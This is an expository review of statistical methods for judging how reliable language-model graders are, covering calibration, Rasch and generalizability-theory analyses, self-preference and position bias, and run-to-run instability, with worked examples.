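
### Repeated marking and calibration

A tester might hope to improve an automated grader by having it mark every answer several times and averaging the results. This makes the marks more repeatable. Sunkavalli measures repeatability as

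φ(k) = essay variance / (essay variance + repeat variance / k),

where k is the number of times the model marks each essay. With the average figures for the twelve models, an essay variance of 13,716 and a repeat variance of 1,877, φ is 0.88 for a single mark and 0.96 for the average of three. Nine of the models reached 0.80 with one mark and the other three with two. With random word choice turned off, 38% to 100% of the repeat variance disappeared, depending on the model, while average severity moved by no more than 9 points.

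The formula leaves out severity, so a grader that always marks 189 points too low can have a φ of 1. Averaging also doesn't remove a model's consistent disagreements with people about particular essays. Even with three marks averaged, the best model matched one trained rater more closely than the other trained rater did on only one of the four English sets. On the set where it did worst, its typical error was 3.54 points on a 12-point range, compared with 1.88 for the other rater.

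Calibration corrects part of what averaging leaves. The tester has people mark a few of the answers, calculates how far the model's marks differ from theirs on average, and adjusts all its other marks by that amount. On Portuguese essays that Sunkavalli had not used for the adjustment, the average model's typical error changed as follows:

| Human-marked essays | Typical error |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
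| 10 | 167 |
| 30 | 162 |
| 100 | 160 |

Adjusting the average mark using ten essays reduced the error by 24 points, and using another 90 essays reduced it by only 7 more. Adjusting both the average and the spread of the marks using 100 essays brought the error down to 154. A more flexible method that matched the whole distribution of marks left a higher error of 178, because it fitted chance features of those 100 essays. The remaining error of 150 to 160 points comes from disagreement about particular essays and from errors in the human marks.

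That remainder matters a great deal when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed on the human marks but failed on Nova Lite's. Calibration with 100 essays reduced this to 10%, but another 16% then failed on the human marks and passed on Nova Lite's. The two sets of marks still gave different results for about a quarter of the essays, so the calibrated marks could be used much more reliably to compare two large groups of essays than to decide whether one student passes.

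A correction for a model's severity also applies only to the rubric it was estimated on. When the models gave the Portuguese essays a single overall mark instead of five separate ones, some became more severe and others more lenient, with changes ranging from −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human marks. An evaluator who replaces a checklist with an overall scale therefore needs new human marks to re-estimate the correction.

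### A hate-speech scale with categories out of order

Sachdeva and Boudol placed nine models on a scale already calibrated with human ratings. The ratings came from 11,143 people, who answered ten questions about social media comments. The mildest questions ask about sentiment and respect, and the most extreme ask whether the comment dehumanises a group, calls for violence or calls for genocide. Most questions have five answers, for example from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Sachdeva and Boudol kept the estimates from the human ratings of how hateful each comment was and how extreme each question was, then estimated how severely each model rated the comments.

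In this study, a rater with low severity is quicker to choose the more hateful answers. All nine models had lower severity than the median person. GPT-5.4 was at −0.18 logits and Llama 3.3 70B at −1.27, so at each step of the scale, Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful answer were about three times GPT-5.4's (e^1.09). In a larger group of 33 models, more capable ones tended to be closer to the human median (a correlation of 0.52). In both this study and the essay study, most models judged the writer more harshly than people did, as the essay graders gave low marks and these models found more hate.

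The models' severity varied by question, however. They applied the general label "hate speech" more readily than their overall severity predicted, but were more reluctant to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. For example, three-quarters of the people called a comment describing violent acts against disabled people genocidal, compared with one of the nine models, although about 88% of both groups said it called for violence. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest the models read the extreme questions more literally.

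The many-facet model also included a term for each combination of language model and target group. All nine language models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than predicted, while most flagged comments about gay people less readily. Reversing the order of the ten questions in the prompt made the four least capable models significantly less likely to choose hateful answers, and nearly halved GPT-OSS 120B's odds of choosing the higher of two adjacent ratings.

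The models' answers to the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide also showed that the five-point scale wasn't working as intended. In the many-facet model, a threshold is the point where two neighbouring answers are equally likely. The threshold between "agree" and "strongly agree" should be higher than the one between "neither" and "agree", but the models' thresholds for these questions followed no consistent order.

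For example, on a scale with three answers, the table gives the chance of each answer for a comment in the middle of the scale, with the same two thresholds in the right order and in the wrong order.

| Thresholds, in logits | Lowest answer | Middle answer | Highest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, then 1 | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| 1, then −1 | 42% | 16% | 42% |

In the second row, the middle answer is never the most likely one. As comments become more extreme, raters switch from the lowest answer to the highest. An average of 2 would mean that about half the raters gave a 1 and half gave a 3, but a reader would think the comment was moderately violent.

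Raters can still agree closely when they use a scale like this. If most comments plainly don't call for violence and a few plainly do, everyone gives the first group the lowest answer and the second group the highest, so agreement is high even though the middle answers carry almost no information. The violence question is an example, with an agreement coefficient (Krippendorff's alpha) of 0.758. The usual remedy is to merge answers, and these three questions had already been reduced to two answers when the collection was built, because human raters had trouble with them too.

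High agreement among models can also hide a shared difference from people. On nine of the ten questions, the models agreed with one another more than the human raters did. Their alpha on the general hate-speech question was 0.861, one of their highest, but that was where they agreed least with the typical human answer. The models all leaned the same way, so adding more of them to the panel wouldn't have exposed this difference.

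### Consistency across prompts

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested whether trivial changes to the instructions affect a grader. They gave seven language models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4, an original prompt and three variants: one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks, and one with a few words replaced by synonyms. They then fitted the graded-response model so that each answer had the same quality value under every prompt, while each prompt had its own discrimination and thresholds.

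The consistency measure takes the variation in estimated quality among answers that received the same mark, then calculates how much that variation changes from prompt to prompt. A value below 0.10 counts as acceptable. No model met both this standard and a separate reliability standard on every criterion. When grading the fluency of news summaries, GPT-4o scored 0.06 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 0.60. Results were much worse for images, where Gemini 2.5 Flash scored at least 1.0 on every criterion.

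More detailed instructions usually helped. For the naturalness of dialogue, they reduced GPT-4o's figure from 0.28 to 0.10, and asking it to reason first reduced the figure to 0.01. But the reasoning step raised GPT-4o-mini's figure from 0.21 to 0.47, so a change that improves one grader may not improve another.

Each of these figures is based on only four prompts, so small differences between models mean little. The measure also isn't designed to detect a change in severity. If a synonym made a grader stricter about every answer, answers that share a mark could still be about as similar as before. Sunkavalli's comparison of average marks under two wordings tests for a change in severity more directly.

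Choi and colleagues' second measure, marginal reliability, divides the variance of the estimated qualities by that variance plus the average estimation error. They treat a value below 0.7 as a sign that the model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". All seven models scored well below this, at 0.34 to 0.53, when judging whether a reply in a dialogue was understandable. The task may be the cause, since seven quite different models are unlikely to share the same incapacity, and the criterion allowed only two marks, which gives any rater little chance to show differences in quality.

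### What KR-20 measures

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, makes this objection in general form. Choi and colleagues' reliability depends partly on how much the answers differ in quality, and the same is true of KR-20, a classical coefficient that testers can calculate from a grader's yes-or-no marks without any human marks. It measures whether the criteria on a checklist tend to be met together:

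KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σp(1 − p) / variance of the totals),

where K is the number of criteria and p is the share of answers that meet each one.

In the following invented example, two graders mark four answers on four criteria. The first grader makes no mistakes. The second forms an overall impression of each answer, then passes or fails it on all four criteria based on that impression.

| Answer | Error-free grader | Impressionistic grader |
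|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 3 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Both graders pass half the answers on each criterion, so Σp(1 − p) is 4 × 0.25 = 1. The error-free grader's totals are 3, 3, 1 and 1, with a variance of 1, which gives

KR-20 = 4/3 × (1 − 1/1) = 0.

The impressionistic grader's totals are 4, 4, 0 and 0, with a variance of 4, which gives

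KR-20 = 4/3 × (1 − 1/4) = 1.

The coefficient is 1 for the grader that gets a quarter of the marks wrong and 0 for the error-free grader. The error-free grader would also have a coefficient of 1 if two of the answers met every criterion and the other two met none, so a tester who sees only the coefficient can't tell whether it reflects the answers or the grader's halo effect.

Zhu found the same problem with a real model. The test assembled short science answers from prepared sentences, so the correct mark for each of ten criteria was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 returned usable marks for 180 answers. KR-20 was 0.5223 for its marks and 0.5231 for the correct ones. The low value is therefore not evidence that Haiku graded unreliably, since an error-free grader would have received almost the same one.

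The close match was partly a coincidence. Haiku got 4.72% of the marks wrong, and random errors at that rate would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47. But Haiku's errors tended to fall on the same answers, which raised KR-20 again. In simulations with the same error rate, changing only how widely the answers varied in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. Sunkavalli's φ has the same weakness, because its formula includes the variance among the essays.

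The error rates are much more informative about the grader. Haiku accepted 10.4% of the elements that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present, so almost all its mistakes were lenient. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so the tester can see which lines to rewrite. The error rates exclude 30 further answers for which Haiku's output was unusable. Zhu calculates that, at a pass mark of five elements, Haiku's decisions were right for 92.8% of the answers with usable output, but for 79.5% of all answers if every unusable output counts as an error.

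Calculating a grader's error rate requires some answers whose correct marks are known. Without them, a tester can still reword the grader's instructions several times and measure how much the marks change, as Choi and colleagues did. This shows how stable the marks are, but not whether they are correct.

### Which summaries are hard to grade

Human marks are most useful for the answers a model is likely to misgrade, which may not be the ones people find difficult. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 small models of up to 14 billion parameters with eight human raters on 1,600 summaries of news articles. The raters scored each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance.

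The researchers fitted the many-facet model separately to the marks from human raters and from automated graders. They measured how far, on average, each summary's marks were from the model's predictions. A large distance means that raters marked the summary erratically, after allowing for its quality and each rater's severity.

People and models agreed moderately on which summaries were good (correlation 0.37) but much less on which were hard to mark (rank correlation 0.09). With only the three expert raters and the seven larger models included, the correlation for quality rose to 0.69, but the one for difficulty stayed at 0.09.

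A correlation that low doesn't prove that people and models find different summaries difficult. With three to eight human raters, the average distance for any one summary is a very noisy figure, which lowers the correlation. The averages over all 1,600 summaries are more reliable, and they show a clear difference. The researchers called a mark hard if its distance was above the median for that group of raters:

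| Quality | Hard for people | Hard for models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the article | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

To judge consistency, a rater has to check each claim in the summary against the article, which may be difficult for small models. Coherence is more a matter of taste, so people's marks may vary while models' marks are similar. This agreement doesn't make the models' coherence marks better, since they may all be making the same mistake. A tester with a limited budget could use these results to have people check the consistency marks first. Larger models might show a different pattern.

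### Longer answers and a model's own answers

An automated grader can also distort a comparison of systems by favoring longer answers or answers it wrote itself, even when its average severity is correct. Both biases are hard to establish, because a longer answer may be longer for a good reason and a strong model's own answers may really be the best.

In Zhu's science answers, the number of sentences correlated at 0.63 with the correct score because an answer that covers more elements needs more sentences. A good grader should therefore give longer answers higher marks on average. Zhu made length a weaker clue by often replacing a missing element with a false or irrelevant sentence of similar length on the same subject. A grader that rewards length rather than content would give credit for these sentences. Testers can do the same check on real answers by adding sentences that contribute nothing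 and seeing whether the marks rise.

Length can also affect how erratic the marks are. In Cong and colleagues' data, longer summaries were more likely to be easy for people but hard for models to mark for fluency. The pattern was the opposite for relevance and coherence. These results concern how hard the summaries were to mark, so they don't show that the models preferred longer ones.

For self-preference, Zhu points to work by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, who reported in 2024 that language models recognise and favour their own text. To check a particular grader, a tester needs at least two graders, the systems they are based on, and some human marks. Suppose the average marks out of 5 are as follows:

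| Grader | Answers by system A | Answers by system B |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| System B | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Human raters | 4.3 | 3.9 |

Each system ranks itself first, but only B favours itself compared with the human marks. A puts its own answers 0.4 points ahead of B's, and so do people. B puts its own answers 0.2 points ahead when people put them 0.4 behind, so it favours itself by 0.6 points. The comparison uses only differences within each row, so the graders' overall severity doesn't affect it. Without the human marks, the tester would know that the two graders differ by 0.6 points but not which one is biased.

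In the many-facet model, the 0.6 points correspond to an extra term for one combination of grader and system, like the term Sachdeva and Boudol used for combinations of model and target group. Correcting for average severity would not remove it. The simplest precaution is to avoid using a model as a grader when its own answers are among those being graded, though related models may favor the same answers.

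### Choosing between research proposals

For some questions, such as which of two research proposals is more promising, no one can write a reference answer or observe the right one soon enough to be useful. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models judge proposals as experienced AI safety researchers do. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for experiments, and groups of four researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

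Before discussion, one researcher's preferences matched those of the other pair 53% of the time, barely more than chance. After discussion, the figure was 68% for preferences held with strong confidence. The other pair had not taken part in the same conversation, so the improvement can't come simply from two people persuading each other. Some of the original disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

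Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimated human agreement on these pairs at 77%, using a score for each proposal from a randomly chosen researcher, so the two scores in a pair might have come from different people. For the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers in 60% of 92 pairs. The standard error is about 5 points, so even this result is barely distinguishable from guessing, and the differences between models are too small to rank them. Fable 5 scored higher, 69%, on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, the models seemed to give too much weight to how closely each one answered it. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol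 scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general benchmarks for AI agents.

A perfect judge of proposals wouldn't score 100% on this test either. If each researcher independently picks the better proposal with probability q, two of them agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 77% then implies that q is about 0.87, so a perfect judge would match the recorded choice about 87% of the time. The choices also reflect what researchers expected to be valuable, and nobody has carried out all the proposals to check those expectations.

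A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that *TASTE* gave neither the researchers nor the model, Fable 5, a fair chance. The commenter estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, while Fable 5 wrote very little before choosing and couldn't search the web. More time could raise the model's score, but it could also change the human choices that the score depends on.

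## How many questions and graders a rubric score needs

A tester who finds a rubric score too noisy can add questions, add graders or run the same grader again. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963, predicts how much each change would help. It splits the variation in a set of scores into components, one for each source, and uses them to calculate the reliability of untried test designs. In AI evaluation, the tester wants to measure lasting differences between AI systems, just as school tests usually measure differences between students.

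If every grader scores every system's answer to every item, the scores vary for seven reasons:

| Component | What makes it large |
|---|---|
| System | Some systems are better than others on average |
| Item | Some questions get lower marks whoever answers them |
| Grader | Some graders are more severe than others |
| System-by-item | Systems have different strengths, so their order changes from question to question |
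| System-by-grader | Graders have different preferences, so the order of the systems changes from grader to grader |
| Item-by-grader | Graders are stricter about some questions than about others |
| Remainder | Everything else, including marks that would change if the grader ran again |

When all the systems answer the same items and the same graders mark them, a hard question or a severe grader lowers every system's score equally. The item, grader and item-by-grader components therefore cancel out of a comparison between two systems. Three sources of error remain. With n items, g graders and one run,

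error variance = system-by-item / n + system-by-grader / g + remainder / (n × g)

reliability = system / (system + error variance)

smallest detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2 × error variance).

The last formula gives the smallest gap between two systems' average scores that would be statistically significant at the 5% level. It doubles the error variance because both averages contain error. A study would miss a true gap of exactly this size half the time. For 80% of studies to detect a gap, the true gap must be about 1.4 times as large.

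Severity matters again when a tester compares a score with a fixed standard instead of another system's score. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three models judge whether 141 responses to a safety benchmark were safe. Differences in the judges' average strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the overall result, more than any other source. These differences would matter a great deal when reporting the percentage of safe responses, but much less when ranking systems that all three models had judged.

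### A worked example

Suppose a rubric runs from 0 to 5 and the variance components are 0.04 for systems, 0.30 for system-by-item, 0.02 for system-by-grader and 0.60 for the remainder. With one grader and 30 items, the error variance is 0.30/30 + 0.02/1 + 0.60/30 = 0.05. The reliability is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.05), or 0.44, and the smallest detectable difference between two systems is 1.96 × √(2 × 0.05), or 0.62 points. The systems' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so most pairs of systems differ by much less than 0.62 points.

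| Graders | Items | Error variance | Reliability | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.050 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 300 | 0.023 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 0.020 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.023 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 300 | 0.008 | 0.83 | 0.25 |

Going from 30 items to 300 improves reliability as much as going from one grader to three, but it requires 270 new items and 300 judgments instead of 90. For a fixed number of judgments, the error is smallest when the first two terms of the formula are equal, which here means about 15 times as many items as graders (0.30/0.02).

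Adding questions can't remove the system-by-grader term, because it recurs on every question. If a grader likes headings and bullet points, and one system uses them in every answer, that system gains a little on each question, and averaging over questions doesn't reduce the gain. Only adding graders with other preferences can dilute it.

Brennan's teaching text *Generalizability Theory* (1992) shows the same effect in an example where students each write three essays for two raters and the reliability is 0.74. The classical formula for lengthening a test predicts that six essays would raise the reliability to 0.85, but it assumes that more essays would reduce all of the error. Generalizability theory predicts 0.82, because the scores still depend on the same two raters.

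### Answer keys and fixed graders

Scoring with a fixed answer key has no system-by-grader term, because anyone who applies the key gives the same scores. All the remaining error shrinks as the test gets longer, just as the standard error of accuracy does. Messing's analysis of MMLU, which is scored with a key, had no grader component, and differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the uncertainty. A key, or the software that reads the chosen letter, can still favour one system, but it does so every time, so the formula counts the advantage as a real difference between systems.

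A tester could also declare a single grader part of the benchmark. In the worked example, the 0.02 would then count as real, and the reliability with one grader and 30 items would rise from 0.44 to 0.67 (0.06/0.09) without any score changing. But the tester could claim only that one system does better than another according to this grader. Zhu points out that data from one grader under one prompt contain no separate component for the grader. A tester with only one grader therefore gets the higher figure, even if the report doesn't limit its claim to that grader.

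Ordinary confidence intervals have the same problem. Messing had three models, each with five versions of the prompt, score 4,676 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. With 100 pairs, 95% intervals based on one model and one prompt contained the average across all 15 combinations about 95% of the time. With 2,000 pairs, they contained it only 78% of the time, because the intervals had narrowed around the average for that one model and prompt.

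When raters are trained and rubrics are clear, the choice of tasks often matters much more than the choice of raters. *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2000) describes a Californian science test in which three raters marked five practical tasks. The student-by-rater variance component was zero, and the student-by-task component was 0.493, larger than the 0.298 for students. Reaching a reliability of 0.80 took only one rater but nine tasks.

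Human raters can also disagree so much that no number of questions will help. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) had three Bangla speakers rate how well emojis from eight AI systems captured the emotion of 290 sentences. The usual analysis found significant differences between 19 of the 28 pairs of systems. An analysis that treated the three raters as a sample of possible raters found no significant differences. The researchers estimated the reliability at 0.336 and calculated that reaching 0.8 would take 27 raters. Even 27 may be too few, because the raters disagreed about the systems more than the systems' averages differed, as one would expect if the systems were equally good.

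### The single-grader ceiling on real benchmarks

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) estimated the components for automated graders from 350,000 judgments. Nine models scored answers from 42 systems (14 language models with three prompts each), three times each, using one general rubric from 0 to 5. The items came from three public benchmarks of open-ended requests (MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2) and from a set that Anand had selected for separating systems well. That set used a slightly different group of systems.

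With one grader and unlimited items, only the system-by-grader error remains, so the highest possible reliability is

single-grader ceiling = system / (system + system-by-grader).

| Item set | Ceiling, all nine graders | Ceiling, six current graders | Graders needed for 0.8 with 30 items (nine / six) | Smallest detectable difference, one of nine graders, 30 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 / 5 | 0.63 |
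| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 / 3 | 0.58 |
| Selected items | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 / 1 | 1.24 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 / 1 | 0.71 |

Three of the nine graders were included to test the method: a deliberately weak model, an outdated one, and a second copy of another grader accessed through a different provider. Anand therefore treats the results from the six current graders as the main ones. With those six, three of the four item sets exceed the conventional threshold of 0.8. Anand concludes that a single current grader can't reach 0.8 on MT-Bench with any number of items, but the 95% interval for the maximum it could reach is 0.68 to 0.87, so the data don't settle whether it can.

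The choice of graders affects the result. On MT-Bench, leaving out only the outdated grader raised the ceiling from 0.600 to 0.649, and leaving out only the weak one raised it to 0.691. The two copies of the same model disagreed about systems at most 5% as much as different current models did, so adding copies of a grader adds almost no new information. Readers therefore need a list of the graders to interpret a published reliability.

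The choice of systems matters too, for the same reason that KR-20 depends on how much the answers vary. Measuring the 14 models instead of the 42 combinations of model and prompt lowered MT-Bench's ceiling with nine graders from 0.600 to 0.404. One grader would put two neighbouring systems in the top ten in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

### Comparing published improvements with the error

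Anand also collected 60 published improvements on model-graded tests and converted them to a 0-to-5 scale. The median improvement was 0.28 points. With one grader and each benchmark's usual number of items, the smallest detectable differences ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points.

Most of those 60 improvements came from other tests, whose error Anand had not measured, so the fairest comparison is for the 17 that came from MT-Bench. Their median was 0.17 points, and all of them were smaller than 0.54 points, the smallest difference that MT-Bench's 80 items can detect. The 0.54 figure allows for the grader being any of the nine, including the weak one. Without the system-by-grader term, Anand's figures imply a smallest detectable difference of about 0.25 points, which is still larger than most of the 17 improvements. The improvements may be real, but even the narrow claim that the same grader would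 prefer the new system on other questions is usually unproven.

### What a larger panel can't average out

Averaging several graders reduces their disagreement about systems roughly as the formula predicts. When Anand combined graders in groups of two or three, the remaining system-by-grader variance was between 0.93 and 1.11 times the predicted value. With a budget of 120 judgments on MT-Bench, the best design was 30 items and four graders, and with 1,080 judgments it was 108 items and ten graders. Running each grader once per item was best at every budget.

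But the formula treats anything the graders have in common as correct. If they all favour long answers, that preference becomes part of the system component and makes the scores look more reliable. To measure shared errors, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven model families how two sentences were logically related. A hundred people had already labelled each pair. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so by the formula for clustered samples the nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2, independent graders. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimated that a different panel of ten open-weight models was equivalent to 3.5 independent graders, and found that differences in model family or prompt style didn't explain the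 shared errors.

These results are consistent with Anand's. Adding graders makes the average score more repeatable, but it brings that score closer to the average such models would give, which may differ from what people would give. On a collection of news summaries, Anand found that going from one grader and 10 articles to nine graders and 50 articles raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959, while the rank correlation with human experts rose only from 0.596 to 0.710.

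Using a panel of graders can even make scores worse. In *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026), 16 models rated transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons. The models agreed with one another more than with trained observers, and combining their ratings worsened the match with how much the pupils learned.

### Changing the rubric

Most of the results above use Anand's general rubric. MT-Bench has its own instructions, a scale from 1 to 10, and reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. Anand compared the two methods using the same 38 systems, 33 items and eight graders. MT-Bench's method raised the single-grader ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798 and cut the number of graders needed for a reliability of 0.8 with 30 items from 18 to 3.

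This is a large gain for almost no extra cost, but most of it came from a wider spread between the systems. The smallest detectable difference fell only from 0.61 to 0.56 points on the 0-to-5 scale. Anand changed the instructions, the scale and the references at the same time, so we can't tell which helped.

With MT-Bench's own method, the number of items one grader needs rises steeply with the target reliability. One grader needs 77 items to reach 0.75, which two graders reach with 30. To reach 0.78, one grader needs 209 items. For 0.80, Anand's estimate was 860 items using all the data, but no number of items was enough using only the matched set. The highest reliability one grader could reach with unlimited items was 0.804 in the first case and 0.798 in the second, a difference well within the error of the estimates. A tester whose calculation calls for hundreds of extra items should probably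 add a grader instead.

### Paired comparison

A tester can show the grader two answers and ask which is better, instead of asking for a score for each. Anand had four graders compare answers from 12 systems with those of a fixed opponent, GPT-4o-mini, on 24 items. Each answer appeared first in half the comparisons. The single-grader ceiling rose to 0.986, and one grader with 24 items reached a reliability of 0.93.

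Only 11 systems and 19 items in the experiment had complete results, and the systems ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to far more recent models. Such a wide range makes any test look more reliable. Without the 2023 models, the ceiling was still 0.954 or 0.974, depending on which answer came first, but the 95% interval went as low as 0.824, below the 0.929 and 0.918 that current graders achieved with a rubric on the two best item sets. Paired comparison clearly beats a general rubric on MT-Bench, but its advantage over rubric scoring with well-chosen items is less certain.

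It also introduces position bias. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. If a system beats its opponent 52% of the time when shown first and 43.4% when second, its balanced win rate is 47.7%, so a tester who always shows it first would pick the wrong winner. The effect reached 25 points for one system, so subtracting a standard correction won't work. Testers need to run both orders, which doubles the number of judgments.

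The median improvement in 53 published comparisons of win rates was 7.0 points. With both orders balanced and one grader, the smallest detectable difference was 19.1 points for 30 items and 10.1 for 500. Anand's estimates suggest that the graders are the main limit, although Anand attributes it to the noise in a few hundred wins and losses. The system-by-grader variance was 0.0011, so even with unlimited items the smallest detectable difference would be 1.96 × √(2 × 0.0011), or 9.2 points. Adding a second grader would reduce it to 7.5 points with only 500 items. The system-by-grader variance is tiny compared with the spread of the systems' win rates, which ran from 10% to 87%, and so the reliability is high, but it is large compared with a 7-point improvement.

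Paired comparisons may also be easier to manipulate. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), adding irrelevant features that the grader favored reversed about 35% of paired preferences but only 9% of the preferences implied by separate scores. Separate scoring also has order effects. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) found that models tend to choose scores listed at particular positions in the rubric, and that the order of the criteria also affects the marks. For most models, averaging over a few random orders reduced the error.

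When paired comparison and ratings give different results, the cause may be how graders use the scale. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) compared model reviews of academic papers with human scores. Paired comparison did better than ratings at first, but its advantage disappeared after recalibration, so it had not ranked the papers better.

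### Choosing items that separate systems

Adding items and graders reduces the error, but a tester can also raise reliability by choosing items on which systems differ more. This is the same idea as selecting items with high discrimination in item response theory. To build the selected set, Anand had five systems answer 71 candidate questions and kept the 38 on which their scores varied most. A model outside the panel of nine scored the answers, so that the selection wouldn't simply reflect the preferences of the graders used later.

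The system variance on the selected items was 0.456, about ten times MT-Bench's 0.044. The other components also grew, with system-by-item variance rising from 0.286 to 0.474, because questions that separate systems often rank them in different orders. The selected set's smallest detectable difference is 1.24 raw points, the highest of the four, but its scores are also more spread out. In standard deviations between systems, the difference is 1.77, which is better than MT-Bench's 2.67 but worse than Arena-Hard's 1.57.

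The gain disappeared when Anand looked only at ten leading models. Differences between systems then made up 1.9% of the variation on the selected items, compared with 2.8% on MT-Bench and 15.7% on Arena-Hard. This is probably because questions that separate strong systems from weak ones don't necessarily separate strong ones from each other. Testers who want to compare leading models should select items using leading models, and check how the selection changes the content. Many of Anand's items contain false premises or several conflicting constraints, and Anand says they don't represent any particular kind of task.

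### Human and model raters of an AP Chinese exam

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) applied the same method to students' writing. Thirty American college students each completed four tasks from the AP Chinese exam, writing two stories based on pictures and two replies to emails. Two trained exam raters and seven models, including ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored every text from 0 to 6. With all four tasks and two raters, reliability was 0.81 for human raters and 0.71 for models.

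The models differed less in severity than the two people did, although two people are too few for a good estimate. Sunkavalli found the opposite with essays. The models' marks were less reliable because the models ranked the students less consistently. On the stories, the remainder was 0.311 for models and 0.068 for people. On the news summaries that Anand analysed, though, experts disagreed about the systems several times as much as models did, relative to the differences between systems.

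Agreement between raters also greatly overstated how well one task measures a student. Two people's marks for the same email correlated at about 0.85, but one person's mark for one email had a reliability of only 0.54 as a measure of how the student would do on such emails in general. For model raters, the figures were 0.65 and 0.29. A reliability of 0.8 required four tasks of each type with one human rater, or two tasks of each type with two.

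Song and colleagues also calculated the reliability of mixed panels. One person and two models gave more reliable marks than three models for both stories and emails. For emails, one person and one model were more reliable still. Every rater had equal weight, so adding the second model reduced the person's share of the mark from a half to a third. These differences are uncertain because the study had only 30 students and two human raters. Still, a tester who adds model raters to a human one could avoid reducing the human's share by keeping that rater's weight fixed.

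## What happens to scores when the grader is rerun or replaced

A reliability estimate describes a grader as it was during the study. Most automated graders run on a company's servers. A tester who resubmits the same answers a month later may get different marks, because the same model can vary between runs and the company can replace it with a new version.

### The same grader run again

A language model set to a temperature of zero, which turns off random word choice, should in theory mark the same answer the same way every time. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested this with four graders on Google's cloud platform. Ten AI systems answered the questions in three benchmarks, and each grader marked the stored answers ten times. On two of the benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, the grader compared each answer with one from a fixed opponent, an older version of GPT-4,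 and chose the better one or declared a tie.

The table shows how often two runs gave different verdicts on the same comparison and how often they put different systems in the top three or top five. The ranges depend on the method used to break exact ties.

| Grader | Different verdict, Arena-Hard | Different verdict, AlpacaEval 2 | Different top three, Arena-Hard | Different top five, Arena-Hard |
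|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0% | 36–56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 0% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 51–62% | 38% |

The true rates may be higher, because cloud platforms sometimes return a saved result for an identical request. Ayyagari didn't switch this off, so some of Haiku's steadiness could come from saved results.

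Most of the verdict changes happened on close comparisons. Gemini gave the same verdict all ten times on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the other 12.5%, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, which gives the overall disagreement rate of 5%.

Averaging over many questions removes most of this noise. If a grader prefers a system's answer with probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of one verdict. Ignoring ties, Gemini's 4.94% disagreement rate gives a variance of 0.0247 per verdict, so reruns give a win rate based on 500 questions a standard error of √(0.0247/500), or 0.7 percentage points. The choice of questions matters more, since the ordinary standard error for 500 questions is 2.2 points at a win rate of 50%.

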